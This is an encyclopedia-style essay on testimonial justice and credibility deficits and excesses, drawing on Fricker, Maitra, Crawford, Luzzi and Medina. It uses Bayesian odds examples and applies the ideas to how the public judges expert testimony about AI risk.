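# Testimonial justice: what hearers owe to speakers, and who is believed about AI risk

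## How a hearer weighs what a speaker says

Testimonial justice is the virtue of reliably correcting for prejudice when judging how far to believe a speaker. The term comes from the philosophy of testimony, where "testimony" includes not only evidence in court but also a passer-by's directions to the station or a physicist's report of a result. Much of the current vocabulary goes back to Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*. Fricker's core claim is that a hearer does a speaker an injustice by believing them too little out of prejudice against the speaker's social group. Philosophers have since argued about nearly every part of that claim. Their disagreements matter in practice wherever the public has to rely on what other people tell it, as in the dispute over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

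### Why beliefs about distant risks rest on testimony

Most of what anyone knows about history, science or politics came from what other people said. David Hume, who was wary of credulity, thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers mostly agree that people learn this way, but they disagree about what entitles people to believe what they are told.

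The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides the debate mainly between reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists, following Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what he hears unless he has a reason to doubt it. Reductionism has trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionism has trouble explaining why a reader seems gullible if she believes an anonymous blogger merely because she has no reason not to. According to Gordon Smith (2020) in *Ethics Explainer*, Immanuel Kant thought people had a presumptive moral duty to believe one another,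 because belief is a mark of respect.

Reductionists can justify trusting a speaker by checking what he says, and for everyday claims this often works. If a man says he has a new puppy, his friends can go and see it, and after a few years of such visits they know how far to trust him about pets. But a hearer cannot observe an event that lies decades ahead, and the measurements and models that bear on it come from specialists, so even someone who reads the arguments takes most of the premises on trust. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives climate change as an example of how a good and complex argument can depend mainly on its source, since many people accept that humans are warming the planet because climate scientists believe it. Such hearers have little means of judging the claim, so they spend their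 effort on judging the speaker.

### Credibility, and the ways to misjudge it

A speaker's credibility is how likely a hearer thinks she is to be right and sincere on the matter at hand. In *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, Pettigrew (2023) distinguishes several reasons a hearer might doubt her. The hearer may think she is a liar, or may think she is honest but relies on a bad method, uses a good method badly, or never had access to the evidence she would need.

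Pettigrew also gives a numerical example. Cal is visiting Glasgow and does not know whether Central station is to his left or his right, so he gives each a 50% chance. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right. Cal's evidence about people who offer directions supports raising his confidence in what she says to 85%. He raises it only to 70%, because he has a prejudice that women are worse at directions than his evidence suggests. If a man had told him the same thing, he would have raised it to 85%. Elspeth suffers a credibility deficit, meaning that Cal gives her less credibility than the evidence about her supports.

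A credibility excess is the opposite fault. Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients bring him questions that call for a specialist. They assume he knows the answers, and he cannot correct them without damaging their confidence in him on matters he does understand. The excess is a burden he didn't ask for, though Fricker thinks excess generally helps a speaker and deficit hurts.

Both terms compare the hearer's judgment with the evidence about the speaker. A hearer who dismisses a competent expert therefore gives her a credibility deficit even if she happens to be mistaken that day. Calibration is a separate test, which compares the credibility a hearer gives with how often such speakers are right. If he gives a certain kind of speaker 80% credibility, about 80 of every 100 things they tell him should be true. A hearer with misleading evidence may follow it faithfully and still be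 badly calibrated. Measuring calibration also takes many settled cases, because a single statement provides almost no evidence about it.

A credibility deficit need not involve prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance on the web, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in her specialism, she discounts his view. He is in fact a medical ethicist whose post is in a medical department. Her mistake was reasonable and, for Fricker, does him no injustice in any serious sense. In a second version of the example, the web search is hopelessly careless. Fricker then faults the woman's reasoning but still finds no injustice, since a stupid mistake does not insult the man as a knower. Fricker concedes that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call it a weak form of injustice.

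Whether a hearer's mistake is honest or prejudiced depends on how the hearer treats contrary evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts the case of Solomon, which Fricker takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone believes that women are poor at abstract thinking, and he meets nothing to suggest otherwise. His belief is false, but he has not been irrational. Then he goes to university and studies beside very able women. If he keeps the belief after that, he is prejudiced. A woman who discussed philosophy with Solomon before and after he met this evidence might notice no difference in how he treated her, which is one reason accusations of prejudice are hard to settle from a single exchange.

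### The arithmetic of taking someone's word

Probability theory gives a definite answer to how far a hearer should move when a speaker asserts something. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance the speaker says it if true ÷ chance she says it if false)

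The prior odds are the hearer's odds before the speaker says anything, and the posterior odds are those he should hold afterwards. The bracketed ratio reflects everything he thinks about her as a source. Dishonesty and incompetence both tend to raise the chance that she says something false, so both shrink the ratio. Jäger and Shackel (2025), who invert the ratio in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, point out that it alone represents the significance of the testimony, and that the prior only scales it.

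Suppose a hearer gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and the speaker would assert it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Her assertion multiplies the odds that it is true by 8, from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of about 47%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and she asserts 80 of them, while 900 are false and she asserts 90 of them. So 80 of her 170 assertions are true.

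The hearer may misjudge how often she would make the claim when it is false. If he puts that rate at 40%, the factor drops to 2 and he ends up about 18% confident. If he puts it at 2%, the factor rises to 40 and he ends up about 82% confident. The first error gives her a credibility deficit and the second a credibility excess. The table adds a hearer who starts from one chance in a thousand.

| Chance she says it if false, as the hearer sees it | Factor | Hearer who starts at 10% | Hearer who starts at 0.1% |
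|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (too high) | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 10% (correct) | 8 | 47% | 0.8% |
| 2% (too low) | 40 | 82% | 4% |

As the last column shows, a hearer can give a speaker exactly the credibility she deserves and still disbelieve her, because he started out thinking her claim very unlikely. Jäger and Shackel use the same fact against the traditional idea that a speaker who knows something can pass the knowledge on just by saying it. In their example, a hearer gives a claim one chance in six and needs to reach 80% before he can count as knowing it, so the speaker's word must multiply his odds by at least 20. A good expert's word may fall short of that with nobody at fault. Disbelief alone is therefore poor evidence of a credibility deficit, and anyone who alleges one has to show that the hearer got the ratio wrong. This is easy to show in Cal's case. He began at even odds, so his final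 odds equal the factor he gave to Elspeth's word, which was about 2.3 when his evidence supported about 5.7.

Hearers seldom have figures for the two rates, so they rely on generalisations about kinds of people. Fricker thinks they must, since conversation leaves no time for anything else. Some of these generalisations are sound. Collins and colleagues relied on them in their experiments, where they attributed a claim about cough remedies to "Michael", described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict.

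Those experiments also varied the claim itself. Some participants read that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read that Valium is. People adjusted their belief in the claim according to the source, as the odds rule requires, but they also judged the source less reliable when the claim was unexpected. The samples were small (99 people in the first experiment and 131 in its companion) and the scenarios were only a few lines long, though Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments.

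The adjustment is reasonable up to a point. In one of the models behind the study, from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose a hearer gives a source an even chance of being reliable. His confidence in her reliability should rise to about 64% if she asserts something he thought 90% likely, and fall to about 17% if she asserts something he thought 10% likely. A low prior therefore lowers both his belief in the claim and his opinion of whoever makes it. This protects him from cranks when the prior is well founded, but when it is badly off, people with true and surprising news lose credibility through no fault of their own, even if he holds nothing against them or their group.

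### Why AI risk is a hard case

Speakers in the dispute over AI fall roughly into three groups. Warners, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, say that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Skeptics, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubt this. Critics of present harms want to focus on the damage existing systems already do, for instance through biased decisions or surveillance, and many of them think talk of extinction distracts from it.

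Few people who listen to these groups can check their arguments, which depend on how machine-learning systems acquire goals and what much more capable systems would do. Specialists are not always in a good position to check them either. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and many of them knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety research.

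Deferring to experts, the usual remedy for a lay hearer, helps him little when they disagree as much as they do about AI risk. Field cites estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from effectively zero, for LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A hearer who wants to defer must first choose which expert to defer to, so he still has to make the judgment he hoped to avoid.

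The lack of precedent is the biggest problem for this calculation. We can count how often a weather forecaster predicted rain on days that stayed dry, but not how often people warn of an AI catastrophe when none is coming. The hearer has to estimate that rate from other evidence, perhaps earlier warnings about technology or the same speakers' record on other questions. The estimate matters a great deal, since raising the false-report rate from 2% to 40% in the worked example lowered the probability that the report was true from 82% to 18%. Hearers cannot yet check whether the warnings are well calibrated, because the outcomes that would test them are not known. Many warners also claim only that catastrophe has some probability, and neither outcome would refute a forecast of 10%. Hearers therefore rely on prestige, affiliation and manner, which may be fair evidence of reliability or a cover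 for prejudice.

If a hearer gets such a judgment wrong, it is not obvious that he has done anything to the speaker. In Pettigrew's example, prejudice keeps Cal from believing Elspeth about where the station is. Most people who hear the story think that he wronged her, but she loses no knowledge, while he misses the chance to learn where the station is. The consequences don't explain her complaint either, since she would have benefited from his prejudice if he had come to Glasgow to murder her partner.

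Fricker regards the hearer's duty as obvious: the credibility he gives a speaker must match the evidence that she is telling the truth. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, doubts that this is enough. She describes male scientists who form no opinion about their female colleagues' reliability, because it never occurs to them to rely on what the women say. Since these men never assess the women's credibility, they don't assess it wrongly, and a duty that only covers how hearers weigh what they hear would give the women no grounds for complaint. Is misjudging a speaker only an error, or does it also wrong her? And is preventing it up to each hearer, or to the institutions that decide whom he hears?

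## Fricker's view: prejudice lowers credibility, and hearers must correct for it

On Fricker's view, Cal wrongs Elspeth when he discounts her directions because she is a woman, even if she loses nothing by it. He would not wrong her if he discounted them just as much through carelessness. Fricker explains why prejudice makes this difference through a theory of social power, because she thinks prejudiced hearers partly control who gets to pass knowledge on.

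### Power, stereotypes and prejudice

Fricker defines social power as a socially situated capacity to control what other people do. A traffic warden uses this power actively when she fines a driver, and passively when the prospect of a fine makes drivers park legally. Power can also operate without anyone in particular exercising it, as can happen when members of a group tend not to vote, for complicated social reasons, and so lose their influence on politics.

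Identity power is social power that depends on shared ideas about social identities, such as what it means to be a woman or a gentleman. The non-voters may stay at home because they think people like them aren't political. Such ideas can govern behaviour even when nobody involved believes them. A woman may know that the stereotype that women are over-emotional is false and still fall silent when a man invokes it.

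Hearers use the same ideas to judge speakers. Fricker defines a stereotype, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a widely held association between a social group and one or more attributes. The association may be accurate or inaccurate, flattering or unflattering, so a hearer who trusts family doctors about rashes is using a stereotype, and a good one. A stereotype becomes a prejudice when people hold on to it against the evidence because they have an emotional stake in it. Fricker is mainly concerned with stakes that are ethically bad, such as contempt for the group. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, points out that even a true stereotype can be prejudiced if the person would have kept it whatever the evidence had been.

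A stereotype can influence someone's judgments without being one of her beliefs. Fricker describes a feminist who sincerely believes in equality but still reacts badly to female political candidates, because an old image of women affects how she sees them. This makes prejudice hard to find by introspection, since someone who checks only her beliefs will find nothing wrong with them.

These parts come together in Fricker's definition of the central case of testimonial injustice. A hearer commits it whenever identity prejudice, meaning prejudice against people as members of a social group, leads him to give a speaker a credibility deficit, and he cannot commit it in any other way. (Fricker leaves out credibility excess because she thinks it does not normally insult anyone as a knower.)

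### Tom Robinson and Marge Sherwood

Fricker takes her first main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. Whoever beat her led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident. In fact, she tried to kiss him and he ran away. The prosecutor asks why he so often did odd jobs for her without pay, and Robinson answers honestly that he felt sorry for her. That answer ruins him, because pity implies that he is in some way better off than a white person, and the jurors cannot accept such a feeling from a black man. They convict him, and he later dies, reportedly while trying to escape from prison.

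Fricker insists that the jurors really believe Robinson is guilty and are not cynics who privately think him innocent. Robinson's lawyer, Atticus Finch, begs them to do their duty and then mutters something that Finch's son takes to be "In the name of God, believe him". For Fricker, believing Robinson is exactly the duty they fail in, because their prejudice keeps them from judging him as a witness by the evidence in front of them.

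Her other example comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. She has good reason, because Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, brushes her aside: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." She is right, and Greenleaf, who badly wants to know what happened to his son, loses his best chance of finding out. He may mean to be kind, since he thinks she is upset and needs a more objective view.

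Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, notes that the jurors think Robinson is lying, whereas Greenleaf thinks Marge is honest but incapable of judging the matter. Prejudice can therefore lower a speaker's credibility by making hearers doubt either the speaker's honesty or their competence.

### Systematic, incidental and pre-emptive injustice

Racial prejudice harms Robinson at work and before the law as well as in the witness box. Fricker calls a testimonial injustice systematic if it comes from a prejudice that, like this one, harms the person in many parts of life, and incidental if it doesn't. Her example of an incidental injustice is a panel of referees at a science journal who have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method. Researchers who use the method get less credibility than they deserve, which may damage their careers and even the progress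 of science, but the prejudice doesn't expose them to unfair treatment by courts or landlords.

The referees object to a method, not a social group, so testimonial injustice in Fricker's broad sense does not require identity prejudice. Identity prejudice also does not always produce systematic injustice. Fricker passes on an anecdote about a large conference attended mostly by research scientists, who thought the few philosophers of science there were out of touch and tended to dismiss whatever they said. The scientists were prejudiced against the philosophers for what they were, but the effects hardly reached beyond the conference.

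An incidental injustice can still do serious harm. If a person has devoted her life to one project, and the people who judge it are prejudiced against her year after year, they can ruin her. Fricker calls injustices that recur over time "persistent", and regards those that are both persistent and systematic as the worst. She focuses on systematic injustice because she wants to know how testimony fits into the wider pattern of social justice.

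Prejudice can also make people less likely to ask members of some group for information at all. Fricker calls this pre-emptive testimonial injustice. Lackey's male scientists, who never think of relying on their female colleagues, come close to this. This kind of injustice is harder to complain about than Greenleaf's put-down, because nobody has rejected a particular statement.

### What the speaker loses

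In Fricker's account, every victim of testimonial injustice suffers a primary harm, which is being wronged by the hearer in her capacity as a giver of knowledge. Secondary harms may follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the primary harm matters because sharing knowledge is linked to the ability to reason, which Fricker regards as central to being human. A hearer who treats someone as unfit to inform others therefore degrades her as a person, even if she doesn't suffer for it afterwards.

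"Harm" may be the wrong word for this. Crawford observes that setbacks and rights violations can each occur without the other. Elspeth's complaint against Cal concerns a rights violation without a setback, which is why it was so hard to explain by its consequences.

Fricker also describes the primary harm as epistemic objectification. A doctor who notices that a patient is slurring his words treats him as a source of information, as she might treat a thermometer. If she asks him what he has taken and believes his answer, she treats him as an informant. Learning from how people look or sound is fine, but on Fricker's account the prejudiced hearer goes wrong by treating the speaker only as a source and denying her standing as someone who knows things.

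The secondary harms are easier to see. Some are practical. Robinson loses his freedom and then his life, and an employee may never become a manager because her colleagues doubt her judgment. Others affect the speaker's mind. If people keep disbelieving her, she may lose confidence in her beliefs, and with it some of her knowledge, or she may never develop the courage to defend an unpopular view. After repeated put-downs, Marge becomes as emotional and incoherent as Greenleaf took her to be, so his judgment starts to look correct.

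*Is Testimonial Injustice Epistemic?* (Almagro Holgado, Navarro Laespada and de Pinedo García, 2021) describes two senses in which Fricker calls the injustice epistemic. It harms the victim as a giver of knowledge and, more narrowly, as a possessor of it. The narrower harm often does not occur. Elspeth still knows where the station is after Cal walks off in the wrong direction, and a confident person may stay confident through years of condescension.

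### How a hearer corrects for prejudice

Fricker's remedy is the virtue of testimonial justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks of a credibility judgment as a kind of perception. A hearer usually just sees someone as trustworthy or not. His upbringing and experience have trained him to see people as he does, and he can retrain himself if they have trained him badly.

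The hearer must first notice that prejudice may be at work. One warning sign is a clash between his beliefs and his reactions, as with the feminist and the female candidates. He must consider his own identity as well as the speaker's. Greenleaf would have had to ask whether it mattered that he was an older man listening to a distressed young woman.

Then the hearer raises the speaker's credibility, aiming for the level he would have given her without the prejudice. This is difficult because he needs to know how much the prejudice lowered it. Cal gave Elspeth's word a factor of about 2.3 when his evidence supported about 5.7, so he should multiply his factor by roughly 2.4. If a hearer with no prejudice made the same correction, out of guilt or politeness, he would give her a credibility excess, ending up 93% confident where the evidence supported 85%.

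A hearer often cannot tell how large the correction should be. Fricker discusses a related situation, in which a speaker struggles to describe an experience because her society has no adequate words for it. Fricker advises the hearer to look for further evidence or, if there is no time, to reserve judgment. This seems equally sensible for someone who suspects that he is prejudiced but doesn't know by how much. Cal, for example, could ask a second passer-by.

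With practice the correction may become spontaneous. Sometimes familiarity is enough, as when a hearer who dislikes a new acquaintance's accent gets to know him and stops noticing it. But prejudices change as society does, and a hearer who has overcome one may pick up another. Fricker therefore expects most people to have the virtue only in part, and to need some conscious vigilance even at their best.

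Fricker's remedy assumes that hearers can notice their own prejudice. Auerback (2021), in *Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?*, accepts her description of the credibility deficit but argues that she has not shown how training in virtue would correct it. According to Altanian and Baghramian's summary in *Themes from Testimonial Injustice and Trust* (2021), one of his reasons is that people often hold identity prejudices without reflecting on them. He also regards the deficit as one effect of a wider social habit of judging people by their group. If so, a man who learned to listen to women more fairly might still underrate them in other ways.

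Fricker (2012), in *Replies to Alcoff, Goldberg, and Hookway on Epistemic Injustice*, defends the virtue of testimonial justice by citing psychological evidence that people can regulate their own prejudiced judgments through reflection. This counts against the claim that correction is impossible, but hearers still have to suspect themselves of prejudice before they will reflect. Crawford mentions one way they might come to suspect it, by comparing their past reactions to different speakers with the same credentials. The comparison may reveal a pattern that no single conversation would, but it requires a good memory or good records, and most people have neither.

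Altanian and Baghramian describe a proposal by the philosopher Ji-Young Lee to rely less on the goodwill of prejudiced hearers and more on bystanders, who can object when someone breaks a norm of conversation that the group has agreed on. In a workplace, a colleague could point out that the chairman has ignored the same woman three times. This doesn't require the colleague to be especially virtuous or the chairman to have noticed anything. Fricker says that individual virtue is only part of the solution, and in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* she argues that public institutions need the virtue too.

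### When a prejudiced hearer owes the speaker nothing

Maitra thinks that if every prejudiced credibility deficit wronged the speaker, testimonial injustice would be implausibly common. She imagines Zara, who has more news than she can read and deletes any article whose writer supports the Tea Party, a right-wing American protest movement. Zara knows little about the movement beyond some offensive placards. One such writer is a trustworthy source on his subject, so Zara gives him less credibility than he deserves, and she will never find out because she never reads such articles. Maitra judges that Zara may be harming herself but does the writer no injustice, because she doesn't owe him a fair assessment.

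Maitra suggests that Robinson and Marge, unlike the writer, have a special relationship with their hearers. Jurors undertake to weigh each witness's evidence, and Marge is almost a member of Greenleaf's family. Such a relationship would also explain why jurors who daydreamed through Robinson's testimony would wrong him even if they had no prejudice. Maitra mentions another possible explanation for the difference between these cases and the writer's, that Robinson and Marge have much more at stake than a writer who loses one reader.

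Neither explanation works well for Elspeth, because she and Cal are strangers and she has nothing at stake, yet most people think he wrongs her. Fricker's defenders could say instead that Zara does commit an injustice, but a very small one. Maitra replies that they would still have to explain what makes some injustices worse than others, and that Fricker doesn't want the wrong to be too easy to commit. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because Fricker was trying to protect hearers who had made an honest mistake, and Zara's mistake isn't honest in that way.

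Maitra also finds the account too narrow, because it excuses hearers who rely on a sound generalisation and happen to be wrong. Fricker's example is a shy man who avoids eye contact and pauses as if inventing his story. The hearer takes him for a liar and, in Fricker's view, does nothing wrong. In Maitra's version, a rape victim reports the crime to a police officer, who dismisses her because of her manner without checking further. The generalisation is as reliable as before, but the officer seems to wrong her, because he could have found out more and it was his job to do so.

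In another of Maitra's cases, a white businessman, Simon, lives in a segregated society whose schools teach black children almost no mathematics. Arthur, who is black, has taught himself accounting and applies to Simon for a job. Simon relies on the accurate generalisation that black people in his society lack the skills, and turns Arthur down without giving him a trial. Arthur suffers all the harms on Fricker's list. Although one might blame the schools and not Simon, who followed his evidence, a trial would have shown Simon that he was wrong about Arthur.

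Maitra's last objection is to Fricker's definition of prejudice as resistance to counter-evidence. David, for example, thinks black people are lazy because a few neighbours in his building are unemployed. Many other black people nearby would prove him wrong, and he would change his mind if he met them. But he dislikes black people and avoids them, so he never has any counter-evidence to resist. Paul, who has known only a handful of women, concludes that no woman can think abstractly. Both men look prejudiced. Fricker could easily accept this point, because she first introduces prejudice as judgment without proper regard for the evidence, which fits both men.

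### Whether the hearer could justify himself to the speaker

Crawford agrees with Fricker that prejudiced disbelief wrongs the speaker but doubts that objectification explains why. Greenleaf does not treat Marge as a thing. He might well trust her to interpret a friend's mood, since the stereotype that women are bad at cool reasoning also says they are good at reading emotions. The jurors who disbelieve Robinson fit the theory even less well, since they could hardly think he was lying unless they thought he knew what had happened.

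Crawford's own account borrows from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She applies this test to Greenleaf by comparing a principle that permits hearers to give a speaker too little credibility out of prejudice against women with one that forbids it. The first principle would deprive women in Marge's position of much of their chance to exchange reasons with others, which Fricker thinks people need to do to settle their beliefs and develop a stable sense of who they are. The second would require men like Greenleaf to make the mental effort to resist a habit. Marge's objection to the first is much stronger than Greenleaf's to the second, so he could not justify his response to her.

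Crawford's test deals with a problem in Fricker's account. Fricker admits it would be melodramatic to say that a single snub stunts anyone's identity, so that damage can't be what makes it wrong. Crawford's test depends on what would happen if hearers generally followed the principle, so one small act can fail it without doing measurable damage. The test also explains why someone who realises he has been prejudiced feels he was unfair, and not merely that he missed a fact.

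However, the result depends on how one describes the principle Zara is following. If it is "Readers may skip articles when they are short of time", it is hard to reject, and she would wrong nobody. But she is also following "Readers may skip articles out of prejudice against the writer's politics", which is easier to reject. Crawford agrees with Maitra that Zara wrongs nobody, but the test can't establish this until someone settles which description to use.

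### Prejudice that leaves credibility exactly right

Fricker, Maitra and Crawford all start from speakers who get too little credibility. Luzzi, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, argues that a prejudiced hearer can wrong a speaker while giving her exactly as much credibility as she deserves. For example, a man might think that what women tell him is generally true, but that they never have good reasons for it. He accepts what a woman says and then explains to her why it is true. He relies on her as he would on a thermometer, and denies that she knows anything. This insults her as a knower each time. If the prejudice is common, it will also follow her through life, so the case meets Fricker's conditions for a central case of testimonial injustice.

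Fricker could answer that the man does give the woman too little credibility, if credibility means being taken to know and not just to speak the truth. Luzzi at first thought this might save Fricker's definition. He changed his mind in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices* (Luzzi 2023), which introduces Kelly, a black lawyer with an upper-class English accent. Kelly tells a colleague, Alex, that a defendant must be withholding information. Alex is prejudiced against black people and in favour of the upper class, and the two prejudices cancel out. Alex believes the claim, takes Kelly to know it, and is exactly as confident as the evidence warrants.

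Luzzi holds that Alex still wrongs Kelly. A natural objection is that Fricker praises her virtuous hearer, who also starts with a prejudice and offsets it. Luzzi replies that Alex offsets one moral flaw with another. Alex will therefore misjudge other speakers, underrating black speakers with ordinary accents and overrating white ones from Eton.

It is less clear that Kelly in particular has a complaint, since Kelly will never notice anything and an unprejudiced colleague would have responded in the same way. Luzzi compares the case to a thief who steals someone's passwords but finds no buyer. The owner's life goes on as before, but the thief has still wronged him. Crawford's test supports the same conclusion, because Kelly could reasonably reject a principle that let hearers give people less credibility because of their race whenever some other prejudice offset the reduction. If that is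 right, a hearer can match credibility to the evidence, as Fricker requires, and still treat the speaker unjustly.

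## The view that too much credibility can also be unjust

Alex, who underrates black speakers and overrates upper-class ones, would believe a white colleague from Eton too readily. Fricker would call this a mistake, but she does not think it is a testimonial injustice. Her critics think it can be, though they disagree about whether it wrongs the colleague or the people he competes with.

### Fricker's reasons for leaving out excess

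One of Fricker's reasons is that excess credibility usually helps the speaker. Even when it is a burden, as it is for the family doctor, it doesn't insult the speaker as someone who knows things. Fricker allows one exception. If people defer to a privileged man all his life, he may become so arrogant and closed-minded that he can no longer learn from criticism. She accepts that this deference does him an injustice over time, though no single instance wrongs him enough to be an injustice on its own.

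Fricker's other reason is that credibility does not have to be shared out. Wealth and health care can run short, so it is hard to say what a fair share would be. Credibility raises no such puzzle for Fricker, since each speaker should get what the evidence supports. Lackey (2020), in *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice*, explains the idea by contrasting land with moral praise. If one person owns more land, less is left for everyone else, but we can praise Abraham Lincoln without praising Martin Luther King any less. Similarly, we can believe that one friend went snorkelling in Thailand and still believe that another went hiking in Peru.

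Fricker holds that a hearer who overrates a speaker still fails in his duty to judge by the evidence. Her critics have to show that this failure can give someone else grounds for complaint against the hearer.

### Medina's proportional view

The philosopher José Medina agrees that credibility is not scarce, but he thinks hearers always judge speakers by comparison. A hearer who trusts one man more than he deserves implicitly treats other people as less trustworthy than that man, even without thinking about them. Medina holds that trust should be proportional to what speakers merit. He also thinks Fricker is wrong to look for the harm in single conversations. In *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011), he treats injustice as developing over time and across social relations, and excess credibility as an undeserved privilege within that pattern.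 On his reading of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors disbelieve Tom Robinson partly because they trust the white witnesses too much.

Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, finds two claims in Medina's argument. The first is that giving a speaker too much credibility upsets the proportion between trust and merit, even if everyone else gets exactly the credibility they deserve. The second is that an excess for one speaker can produce a deficit for another. Picinali thinks this happens only when one of the two speakers' claims must be true and the other false.

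He gives the example of a historian who asks how a war began. One survivor blames state X, and the evidence supports giving that account a 50% chance. Another survivor blames state Y, and the evidence supports giving that account 20%. The remaining 30% covers accidents and other states. If the historian overrates the first survivor and gives X 60%, the extra ten points can come entirely out of the remainder, so the second survivor's account keeps its 20%. A criminal trial has no remainder, because the defendant is either guilty or innocent. Gonzales Rose had made a similar point in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice* (2024), which argues that excess credibility for white prosecution witnesses harms defendants from racial minorities.

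### Two speakers and one decision

If Medina and Gonzales Rose are right about trials, a juror cannot correct for his prejudice just by giving more credibility to the people he underrates. Whittaker (2018), in *Adjust Both*, shows this with invented scores. Robinson deserves 30 points of credibility, and Bob Ewell, the father of the girl who accuses him, deserves 10. A prejudiced juror gives Robinson 20 and Ewell 35. If the juror follows Fricker's advice and raises Robinson's score to 30, he still believes Ewell and votes to convict. He reaches the right verdict only if he also lowers Ewell's score. Real jurors should not convict just because the accuser seems more credible, since the prosecution has to prove its case. But many other decisions go to whichever side seems more credible.

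The odds rule helps to explain what is scarce in such cases. Suppose a city official must decide whether to close a bridge and starts at even odds that it is unsafe. Two engineers have independently reached opposite views. Ann says the bridge is unsafe, and Ben says it is safe. The evidence about the engineers supports a factor of 4 for Ann's word and a factor of 2 for Ben's, so the odds that the bridge is unsafe should be 4 to 2, a probability of 67%. But because of Ben's upper-class accent, the official gives his word a factor of 8. That makes the odds 4 to 8, a probability of 33%, and the official keeps the bridge open.

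The official still gives Ann's word the factor of 4 that it deserves. Fricker is therefore right that trust in a source is unlimited, since the official could give both engineers a factor of 8. But belief is limited, because the probabilities that the bridge is safe and that it is unsafe must add up to 100%. The decision is more limited still, because he has to choose one option. So giving Ben too much credibility can lead the official to decide against Ann, even though his opinion of her is no lower.

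Medina's view suggests that it may lower his opinion of her as well, and an experiment could test this. Participants would all hear the same statement from Ann, and researchers would vary only Ben's accent, which reveals nothing about bridges. They would record how reliable participants thought Ann was, how far they believed her and what they decided. If participants rated Ann less reliable when Ben sounded grander, credibility itself would be rivalrous, meaning that one speaker's gain is another's loss. If her rating held steady but they believed her claim less, only her influence would be rivalrous. The researchers could also have Ben talk about something unrelated, so that he no longer contradicted Ann. If her rating still fell when he sounded grander, that would strongly support Medina.

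Lackey cites psychological research that comes close to this. In one study, white participants compared a black and a white applicant to college, one with better school grades and the other with a better test score. The more prejudiced participants gave more weight to whichever measure favoured the white applicant. Lackey also cites a review by Anthony Greenwald and Thomas Pettigrew, which concluded that favouritism towards one's own group causes more discrimination in the United States than hostility towards others. So excess credibility is probably common. But because participants in the applicant study judged the two applicants side by side, the study does not show whether they overrated one or underrated the other.

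### Influence can run out even if credibility cannot

The history of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, shows how much damage one overrated source can do. According to Clare Beams, the early studies that made the drug popular had no control group and instead compared the women who took it with quite different women from earlier research. In 1953 a randomised, double-blind trial found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors went on prescribing it.

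Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner discuss the case in the programme of the University of Bristol's conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*. They report that doctors used DES for more than three decades despite evidence that it was ineffective and dangerous to both mother and child. In their view, doctors gave pharmaceutical companies more influence than the companies deserved, enough to outweigh credible research and even the doctors' own experience. They accept Fricker's premise that credibility is inexhaustible but argue that influence is limited, so honest researchers may get all the credibility they deserve and still lose influence to a company that gets too much.

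Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, support this with a mathematical model of a scientific community whose members learn from their own results and from each other's. They add one member who promotes a particular conclusion whether or not it is true, and this keeps the community from ever converging on the truth. One remedy is to let the others choose whom to trust, which helps the community but creates a danger that an honest researcher will come to trust the biased source over her own observations.

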